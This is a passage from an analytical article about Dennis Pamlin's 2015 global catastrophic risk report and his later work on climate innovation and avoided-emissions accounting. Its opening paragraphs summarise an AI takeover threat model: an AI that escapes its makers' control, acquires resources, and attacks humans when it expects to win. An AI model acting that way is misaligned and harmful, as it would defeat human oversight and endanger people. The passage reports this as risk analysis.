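Armstrong's AI chapter shows how researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute saw the subject in 2015. He thought nobody could say when human-level AI would arrive and that expert predictions were very unreliable. People could copy such an AI at will, and if it became good at computer research, it might improve itself very quickly. Neither its makers nor regulators could easily control a system that intelligent, and almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources. Unless its goals spelled out the survival and value of humanity in detail, it would tend to build a world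 without people. He considered extinction more likely than lesser harm, because an AI would attack humans only if it expected to win, and one that could bring down civilisation could also kill the survivors. A safe AI, however, could help with most of the other eleven risks. Armstrong also allowed for a milder future in which extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and many AIs of different abilities coexist.

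Pamlin follows the same reasoning in his probability chapter and calls the danger almost "all or nothing", which is why AI has the same figure, 0–10%, in both columns of the full report. One chart in the separate executive summary of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* has 0.01% instead, but this looks like a mistake because other charts there have 0–10%. The range came from the 2008 survey and a 2013 blog post with its comments, and Pamlin warned that many of the people making such estimates had "a passion for AI". He also wrote that nobody could simulate even a simple version of AI, which is no longer a reasonable description of the field.

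A range of 0–10% includes both no danger and the largest danger on the list, so it is of very little use to policymakers. Later estimates mostly fall within it or somewhat above it. In April 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CBS News that he guessed the chance of AI taking over was 10 to 20%. A takeover need not kill everyone, and he gave no timeframe.

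*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces forecasts of human extinction from all causes by 2100. They come from a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests). The median forecast was 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, both far above the 0.135% that Pamlin's figures give without AI.

### Risk as a driver for innovation

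Pamlin's own contribution is easiest to recognise in how he wanted readers to respond to the list. He wrote that the report's real focus was global collaboration rather than the "almost unimaginable impacts", with the new category serving as "a driver for innovation". He had earlier made a similar argument that companies should look for business in solving climate problems. He also returned to video meetings, this time as a way to slow pandemics by reducing travel. He added that fear of infection might lead people to meet by video and so cut carbon emissions, which is roughly what happened for a while in 2020.

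He ended with ten proposals:

1. Leadership networks that bring together finance, security policy, law and groups with solutions.
2. Better and more comparable risk assessments.
3. Early warning systems.
4. Tools for visualising complex systems.
5. Recognition for people and organisations that act early.
6. Reporting of the whole probability distribution, including unlikely outcomes.
7. More attention to the probability of extreme events.
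8. Clearer language about extreme risks.
9. A Global Risk and Opportunity Indicator.
10. A study of whether to set up a Global Risk Organisation.

The most practical proposal concerns language. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. Pamlin pointed out that nobody would call a crash unlikely if an aircraft crashed on one flight in ten. He suggested that summaries for policymakers should give probabilities only as numbers, an easy change that the panel could make without a new treaty.

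The indicator and the organisation were more ambitious. Pamlin wanted the indicator to be part of the UN system and to track the risks separately and together. It would also show who was raising or lowering each risk, who would suffer and who would benefit. The organisation would coordinate probability estimates, early warnings, solutions and legal work. As a first step, he proposed a centre that would gather knowledge and develop proposals but have no power to carry them out.

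Neither seems to have been created in the form he proposed. The indicator would have been politically difficult, since governments would be paying for a UN body to publish the harm they cause. The organisation also raises a problem that Armstrong identified in his pages on governance, which is that countries need global coordination to build either a good system of global governance or a bad one, such as a world dictatorship. Pamlin answered that governance means how society organises itself at every level and does not require a world government.

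### Problems with an infinite impact

Pamlin presents risk as probability multiplied by impact. If the impact is infinite, the risk is infinite for any probability above zero. An asteroid at 0.00013% and AI at 10% would then be equally large risks. Halving the chance of an infinite impact from nuclear war, from 0.005% to 0.0025%, would appear to achieve nothing, because half of infinity is still infinity. Taken literally, the concept of infinite impact can't be used to rank the twelve risks or show whether a policy has helped.

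He anticipated this and wrote that he did not mean "infinite" mathematically. He used the word to remind readers that these risks differ in kind from others, and that ordinary tools such as cost-benefit analysis do not work for them. He offered $86 sextillion, or 86 followed by 21 zeros, for readers who needed a number. The calculation assumes that humanity lasts another 50 million years, with six billion people alive at a time, each living for 100 years. That makes 3 quadrillion people. At $28 million a life, a figure he took from the legal scholar Richard Posner, the total should be $84 sextillion, but the difference is too small to matter in so rough an estimate.

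A finite number makes it possible to rank the risks, but every risk on the list has the same impact, so the order depends entirely on the probabilities and would be the same with any other finite number. The size of the number matters only when someone compares a risk with the cost of reducing it, and there it justifies almost any spending. Reducing the chance of an infinite impact by one in a billion would be worth $86 trillion, more than the world produced in 2015.

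Elsewhere he wrote as if the infinity were literal, saying that "no positive gain can outweigh even a small probability" of such an outcome. That rule fails whenever reducing one of the risks could increase another. In the report's example, more nuclear power would help with climate change but could spread nuclear weapons. Building more and not building more both carry some probability of an infinite impact, so the rule forbids both. The rule also conflicts with his support for developing new technologies that could reduce some of the twelve risks and increase others.

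Pamlin discussed F-N curves, which engineers use to decide how safe a plant or building has to be. The curve shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Regulators divide the chart into three bands, for risks that are intolerable, risks worth reducing if the cost is reasonable, and risks small enough to accept. They can also refuse to accept any probability of an accident that kills more than a set number of people. Pamlin suggested exploring a worldwide version, with the infinite impact threshold as a possible limit.

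This avoids the multiplication, and a government could rank risks by how far each exceeds the acceptable level. Someone still has to choose that level. László Szombatfalvy, the Foundation's founder, asked in his preface what probability of catastrophe people were prepared to accept, and noted that this was not yet on the political agenda. Pamlin's standard, "acceptably low, very close to zero", is too vague for a regulator to apply.

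An endnote quotes the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who argued in 1981 that multiplying probability by consequence loses too much information, because a rare disaster and a common nuisance can have the same product. They defined risk as the whole curve of probabilities and consequences. Their argument supports Pamlin's call to report the full distribution but undermines the multiplication formula in his own diagrams.

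Published criticism aimed specifically at "infinite impact" is hard to find. Pamlin himself had doubts about the name, which he called only the "least bad" in some areas, and he left the final choice to others. The physicist Adrian Kent had made the underlying case in 2000 without calling anything infinite. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he argued that people generally underestimate how bad extinction would be, and that researchers should try to quantify unlikely catastrophes, including extreme climate change. Those two claims cover most of what Pamlin needed and avoid the mathematical problems that infinite values cause.

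### Reception and the Foundation's later reports

The coverage helped spread the list but made its authorship less clear. Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* (15 February 2015) credited the study to "researchers at Oxford University", which describes Armstrong but not Pamlin. OODA Loop, a site covering security and technology, repeated the report's summary, including its claim to be the first list of its kind.

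There is no public date for Pamlin's departure from the Foundation, though his title had changed by April 2015.

The Global Challenges Foundation continued to publish risk reports, but covered fewer risks. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020 Annual Report* covers nuclear, biological and chemical warfare, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, super-volcanoes and AI. Nanotechnology, global system collapse, unknown consequences and bad governance no longer have their own chapters.

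The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* lists five risks, down from twelve in 2015: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Pandemics are no longer on the list, six years after Covid-19. Armstrong's main concern about AI in 2015 was a system that nobody could control, but the 2026 edition covers only its use in military decisions, an area where the Foundation wants a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. That focus suits an organisation concerned with global governance, but it leaves out the danger to which Pamlin had given the highest upper estimate.

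The Foundation kept Pamlin's emphasis on the links between risks and still calls for "a paradigm shift in international cooperation". In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a response for the Global Governance Forum, Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026) welcomed the new edition as timely. They cited roughly 60 active conflicts and seven breached planetary boundaries (the limits within which scientists think humanity can safely operate) as signs of "overlapping and mutually reinforcing strains". Their description is close to global system collapse, a risk that the workshop participants added in 2014 but the Foundation no longer lists.

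## Climate innovation at RISE and later views, 2015 to 2026

After the risk report, Pamlin returned to climate work at RISE, a Swedish research institute, where he has been a senior adviser and has run an international initiative on climate innovation. There he resumed work on how to count the emissions that a product prevents, a problem he had left open in 2010.

### Posts since 2015

The Net-Zero Compatible Innovations Initiative is part of Mission Innovation, which a group of governments launched at the Paris climate conference in November 2015 to speed up clean-energy innovation. According to Carbon Trust's 2020 article *Supporting the delivery of disruptive innovations*, Sweden proposed the initiative, RISE leads it, and it had been running for two years, so it began around 2018. In RISE's *From debt to innovation*, Pamlin describes the 2015 launch as something "we" did, but the earliest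 dated evidence of his post at the initiative is from July 2022, when UN Climate Change's *How Innovation Can Boost Climate Action* called him its executive director. The programme of the June 2024 ICLEI World Congress, a meeting of cities and regions, calls him "Chief Executive Officer" instead.

RISE's article naming Pamlin as executive director was still online in June 2026. That is the best evidence that he still holds the post, though web pages often stay online after someone has left the job.

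His other affiliations are harder to date. In his undated website biography, Pamlin says he is "currently" a senior associate at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a visiting research fellow at a journalism centre at Renmin University in Beijing, and an adviser to the Confederation of Indian Industry's sustainability centre. An undated speaker biography for the International Vienna Energy and Climate Forum lists the same three roles and a fourth at the firm Cybercom, as "accelerator of digital sustainability/net-positive". The biographies share so much wording that he probably supplied both. Neither shows whether he still holds any of the four roles in 2026, or mentions the Global Challenges Foundation.

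### Starting from needs

In these years, Pamlin mainly argues that climate policy is wrong to start from existing emissions, which governments and companies have measured and tried to reduce since the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. He calls this view "static" because it takes today's industries for granted. In RISE's *Shift in focus needed to achieve climate transition*, published around the UN climate conference of November 2022, he asks whether typewriter manufacturers focused on their own emissions would ever have invented the computer.

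Pamlin argues that companies exist to meet needs, not to reduce emissions in their supply chains. He therefore thinks the better question is what people need to live well in a world of nearly 11 billion, and who can provide it. His example is Irish transport policy, which had aimed to electrify the existing car fleet. When officials asked why people drive and what they transport, they began to discuss growing food closer to its consumers, planning cities differently and changing the status of car ownership. RISE doesn't report what Ireland did after these discussions.

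He applies the same test to heavy industry. He says that green steel matters, but that nobody should make steel for oil rigs and that steelworks should get their raw material from scrap in cities instead of mines. A firm that cut the emissions of its steel to almost nothing would therefore still fail the test if the steel went into an oil rig.

Pamlin's argument is also about fairness. At a UN side event in Bonn, he said that the richest 10% of people cause almost 50% of emissions, so for most of the world the problem is how to escape poverty, not how to emit less. A village with hardly any electricity has no emissions to cut, so a fund that pays only for reductions has nothing to buy there. A fund that values avoided emissions could pay for solar panels because the village might otherwise have bought diesel generators. This is an advantage of his approach, but the saving depends entirely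 on a guess about what the village would have done.

His evidence that the economy is already changing is less convincing. He told the Bonn audience that 14 of the 20 largest companies on the Fortune 500 focused on fossil-fuel products in 1992, and only two in 2018. But Fortune's main rankings covered only industrial companies until the mid-1990s, so retailers, banks and telephone companies could not appear in 1992. Part of the fall comes from this change in the list.

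Pamlin admits that people sometimes take him for a climate denier when he tells them not to focus on reducing emissions. He accepts that many places must keep cutting them, but complains that climate leadership has become almost "creative accounting", with offsets and reports that let companies say they are doing a lot.

### Two papers from 2020

He had set out parts of this argument in two papers in 2020. He wrote the first, *Transformations Required for 1.5°C Alignment and Global Sustainability*, for a series by UNEP FI, the UN Environment Programme's network for banks, insurers and investors, and EIT Climate-KIC, a European climate innovation organisation. In it, he says that financial institutions have concentrated on transparency and risk when they should ask which solutions their money supports. He offers a matrix that plots the actions people think society must take on climate change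 against the role they give to an individual company or other stakeholder. Separating the two is useful because two banks can agree that society needs a complete transformation while one sees its job as avoiding bad loans and the other as financing the replacements.

The second paper, *Regenerative Lifestyles*, looks at the Swedish clothing company Houdini and at lifestyles that would leave half the Earth to nature. Pamlin, its lead author, divides a clothing company's impact into the product, the volume sold, and the lifestyle the company encourages. Volume depends on how many garments customers own and how long they use them. He compares four lifestyles, labelled Low, Medium, High and "Obscene", to show differences of an order of magnitude, without claiming precise figures.

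Pamlin takes the rebound effect more seriously in the paper than he did in his WWF work. He notes that more efficient engines led to larger cars and more of them, then to more roads and parking spaces. By the same logic, a jacket with half the usual footprint saves nothing if the customer buys two. The lifestyle category is the most ambitious of the three, and its effects are the hardest to attribute, since someone who buys a hiking jacket may take up local walks or fly to Nepal. Pamlin later used Houdini as an example of transformative change in the 2022 RISE article, which doesn't mention that he had written a paper about the company.

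### How to count avoided emissions

Companies can get credit for meeting needs with fewer emissions only if someone calculates the difference. Pamlin had asked for a standard method in his 2010 report. The Carbon Trust, a British climate consultancy, led the development of the initiative's method, the Avoided Emissions Framework, in 2018. Pamlin runs the initiative but isn't the framework's author.

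The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, meaning what people would use without the new solution, and estimate its emissions.
2. Subtract the new solution's emissions over its whole life, including manufacture.
3. Subtract any extra emissions from rebound.
4. Multiply the saving per use by the expected number of uses.

One example is Mission Innovation's assessment *Sand-Based High Temperature Seasonal Heat Storage by Polar Night Energy Oy* (2020), which concerns a Finnish company that stores surplus wind and solar power as heat in sand. Factories can use the heat later instead of burning coal, oil or gas. All emissions below are in CO2 equivalent.

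| Quantity | Value for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: coal, oil and gas in industry | 795.9 g per kWh |
| Stored heat, including losses | 27.6 g per kWh |
| Saving | 768.3 g per kWh |
| Wind and solar energy that needs storing | 736.8 TWh |
| Share going to this kind of store | 30% |
| Avoided emissions | 169.8 million tonnes a year |

The document gives the saving as 772.8 g in several places. This figure subtracts only the emissions from wind and solar power, not the store's own emissions or its heat losses. The total of 169.8 million tonnes matches the correct figure, but the cover gives about 100 million tonnes, with no explanation of the difference.

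The 30% share is the assessor's assumption. Changing it to 10% or 50% moves the result to 56.6 or 283.1 million tonnes, while a fivefold increase in the emissions from building the store lowers it by only 1.9 million. The result is therefore mostly a market forecast, and the physics of the store hardly affects it. It also covers competing products of the same kind, not just Polar Night Energy's.

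The assessor mentions rebound, the possibility that people will use more energy once it is clean, but doesn't quantify it or include it in the total. In this case the omission may not matter much. If factories used 10% more heat, the extra emissions would be about 0.6 million tonnes if all the extra heat came from the store, but closer to 18 million if it came from the old fuels.

The baseline is a much larger problem. The assessment uses the UN climate panel's emission factors per kilowatt-hour of electricity generated from coal, oil and gas, but assumes that industry burns these fuels mainly for heat. A power station typically loses more than half of its fuel's energy, while a boiler turns most of it into useful heat. In boilers that are 85% efficient, the same fuel mix would emit roughly 330 g per kWh. With that baseline and everything else unchanged, the saving falls from 170 million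 tonnes to about 67 million. The store could also replace fossil electricity, where the higher factors would fit, but the 91% efficiency in the calculation is for heat.

The sensitivity analysis doesn't test the baseline. This matters beyond one Finnish company because the Carbon Trust reported in 2020 that the initiative had assessed a thousand potential innovations, and that Sweden had identified solutions that could avoid a billion tonnes a year by 2030. Pamlin still used the Swedish figure in 2022, when he compared it to 20 times Sweden's own emissions. Six results as large as the one for the sand store would reach a billion tonnes. If the other assessments contain similar errors, the Swedish potential could be far smaller.

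### Objections and the rules that answer them

A company that chooses its own baseline has an obvious incentive to choose one with high emissions. GHG Protocol, which publishes the most widely used rules for corporate emissions, warns in *Estimating and Reporting Avoided Emissions* that many companies estimate the climate benefits of their products inaccurately. It asks them to report harmful effects as well as helpful ones.

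The most detailed recent rules are in *Guidance on Avoided Emissions* (2025), from the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of companies. It requires the baseline to be the most likely alternative and tells companies in doubt to choose the assumption that gives the lower saving. This is a strict test if companies apply it honestly. One of WBCSD's examples is an LED bulb replacing an incandescent one. In the European Union, which has phased out incandescent bulbs, the likely alternative is another LED, so the saving would be close to zero.

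The guidance also warns against comparisons that are too narrow. One electric-car battery may have lower emissions per kilowatt-hour than another but weigh more, so that the car uses more electricity and emits more over its life. Comparing only the batteries would favour the one that leads to higher emissions overall.

Some investors want to take the choice of baseline away from companies. Mirova Research Center's *Avoided Emissions Platform (AEP)* describes a project to build an open reference framework. The project started in 2023 and now has eleven partners. Shared figures would make claims easier to compare, although a market-wide average can still be wrong for a particular customer.

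Double counting, already a problem in the 2010 estimates, remains one: the maker of the sand store, the owner of the wind farm and the factory that buys the heat could each claim all 170 million tonnes. The 2020 version of the initiative's framework offers five ways to handle this:

- accept the double counting
- give everything to the most fundamental technology
- divide it equally
- divide it by cost or value
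- let the parties agree

These can produce very different answers, and the framework leaves the choice open. *Avoided Emissions*, by the investor-services firm ISS STOXX, finds the same problem with physical measures in solar power. Dividing the credit by electricity generated gives nearly all of it to the utilities, while dividing by weight or volume shifts it towards suppliers of materials. WBCSD treats allocation as an optional step. Double counting is a serious problem when investors add up the claims of all the companies in a portfolio, but it does little damage when a city only wants to find promising technologies, which is Pamlin's main use for the numbers.

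The last objection is that a polluter can use the emissions its products save to excuse its own. WBCSD bars companies from subtracting avoided emissions from their own, and sets three conditions for claiming them. The company must have a credible climate strategy, which for larger firms normally means independently checked emissions figures and near-term targets in line with 1.5°C of warming. Recognised climate science must support the solution, which can't be for extracting or selling fossil fuels, so an oil company that connects its field to a cleaner electricity grid can't claim the saving. Finally, the solution must cause a significant reduction in emissions.

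Companies that miss the first condition may still qualify case by case. WBCSD's examples include one whose approved targets are weaker than 1.5°C but which has promised to revise them. But the ban on subtraction goes further than Pamlin's earlier work did, because a company has to make the comparison that WBCSD now rejects to call itself "climate positive" in his 2010 sense. WBCSD also excludes savings from advice, education, nudges and advertising, so a clothing company could not use the guidance to claim much of the lifestyle change that Pamlin wanted to credit in the Houdini paper.

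WBCSD published its avoided emissions guidance in 2023 and a second version in July 2025, but describes it as "not a standard yet". WBCSD's *Launch of the open consultation for the Avoided Emissions Guidance* says the guidance should give the GHG Protocol and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) something to build on. WBCSD's *A new perspective for businesses to scale climate innovations* names Mission Innovation and ISO among the partners. WBCSD's *Avoided emissions* (May 2026) reported growing use of the measure but said its role in investment decisions was "still evolving". The safeguards also bring more reporting and outside review, the sort of compliance work Pamlin complains about. He has said that society should start measuring positive effects "even without perfect data", which is reasonable for choosing what to investigate but not rigorous enough for a claim in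 an annual report.

### AI and global risk after 2015

Pamlin appears to have said almost nothing in public about AI or global catastrophic risk as a subject since the 2015 report. The one clear mention of AI is in RISE's article from around the November 2022 climate conference, which lists AI, digitalisation and streaming as disruptive innovations needed to transform the economy. Unlike the 2015 report, the article doesn't discuss the dangers of AI.
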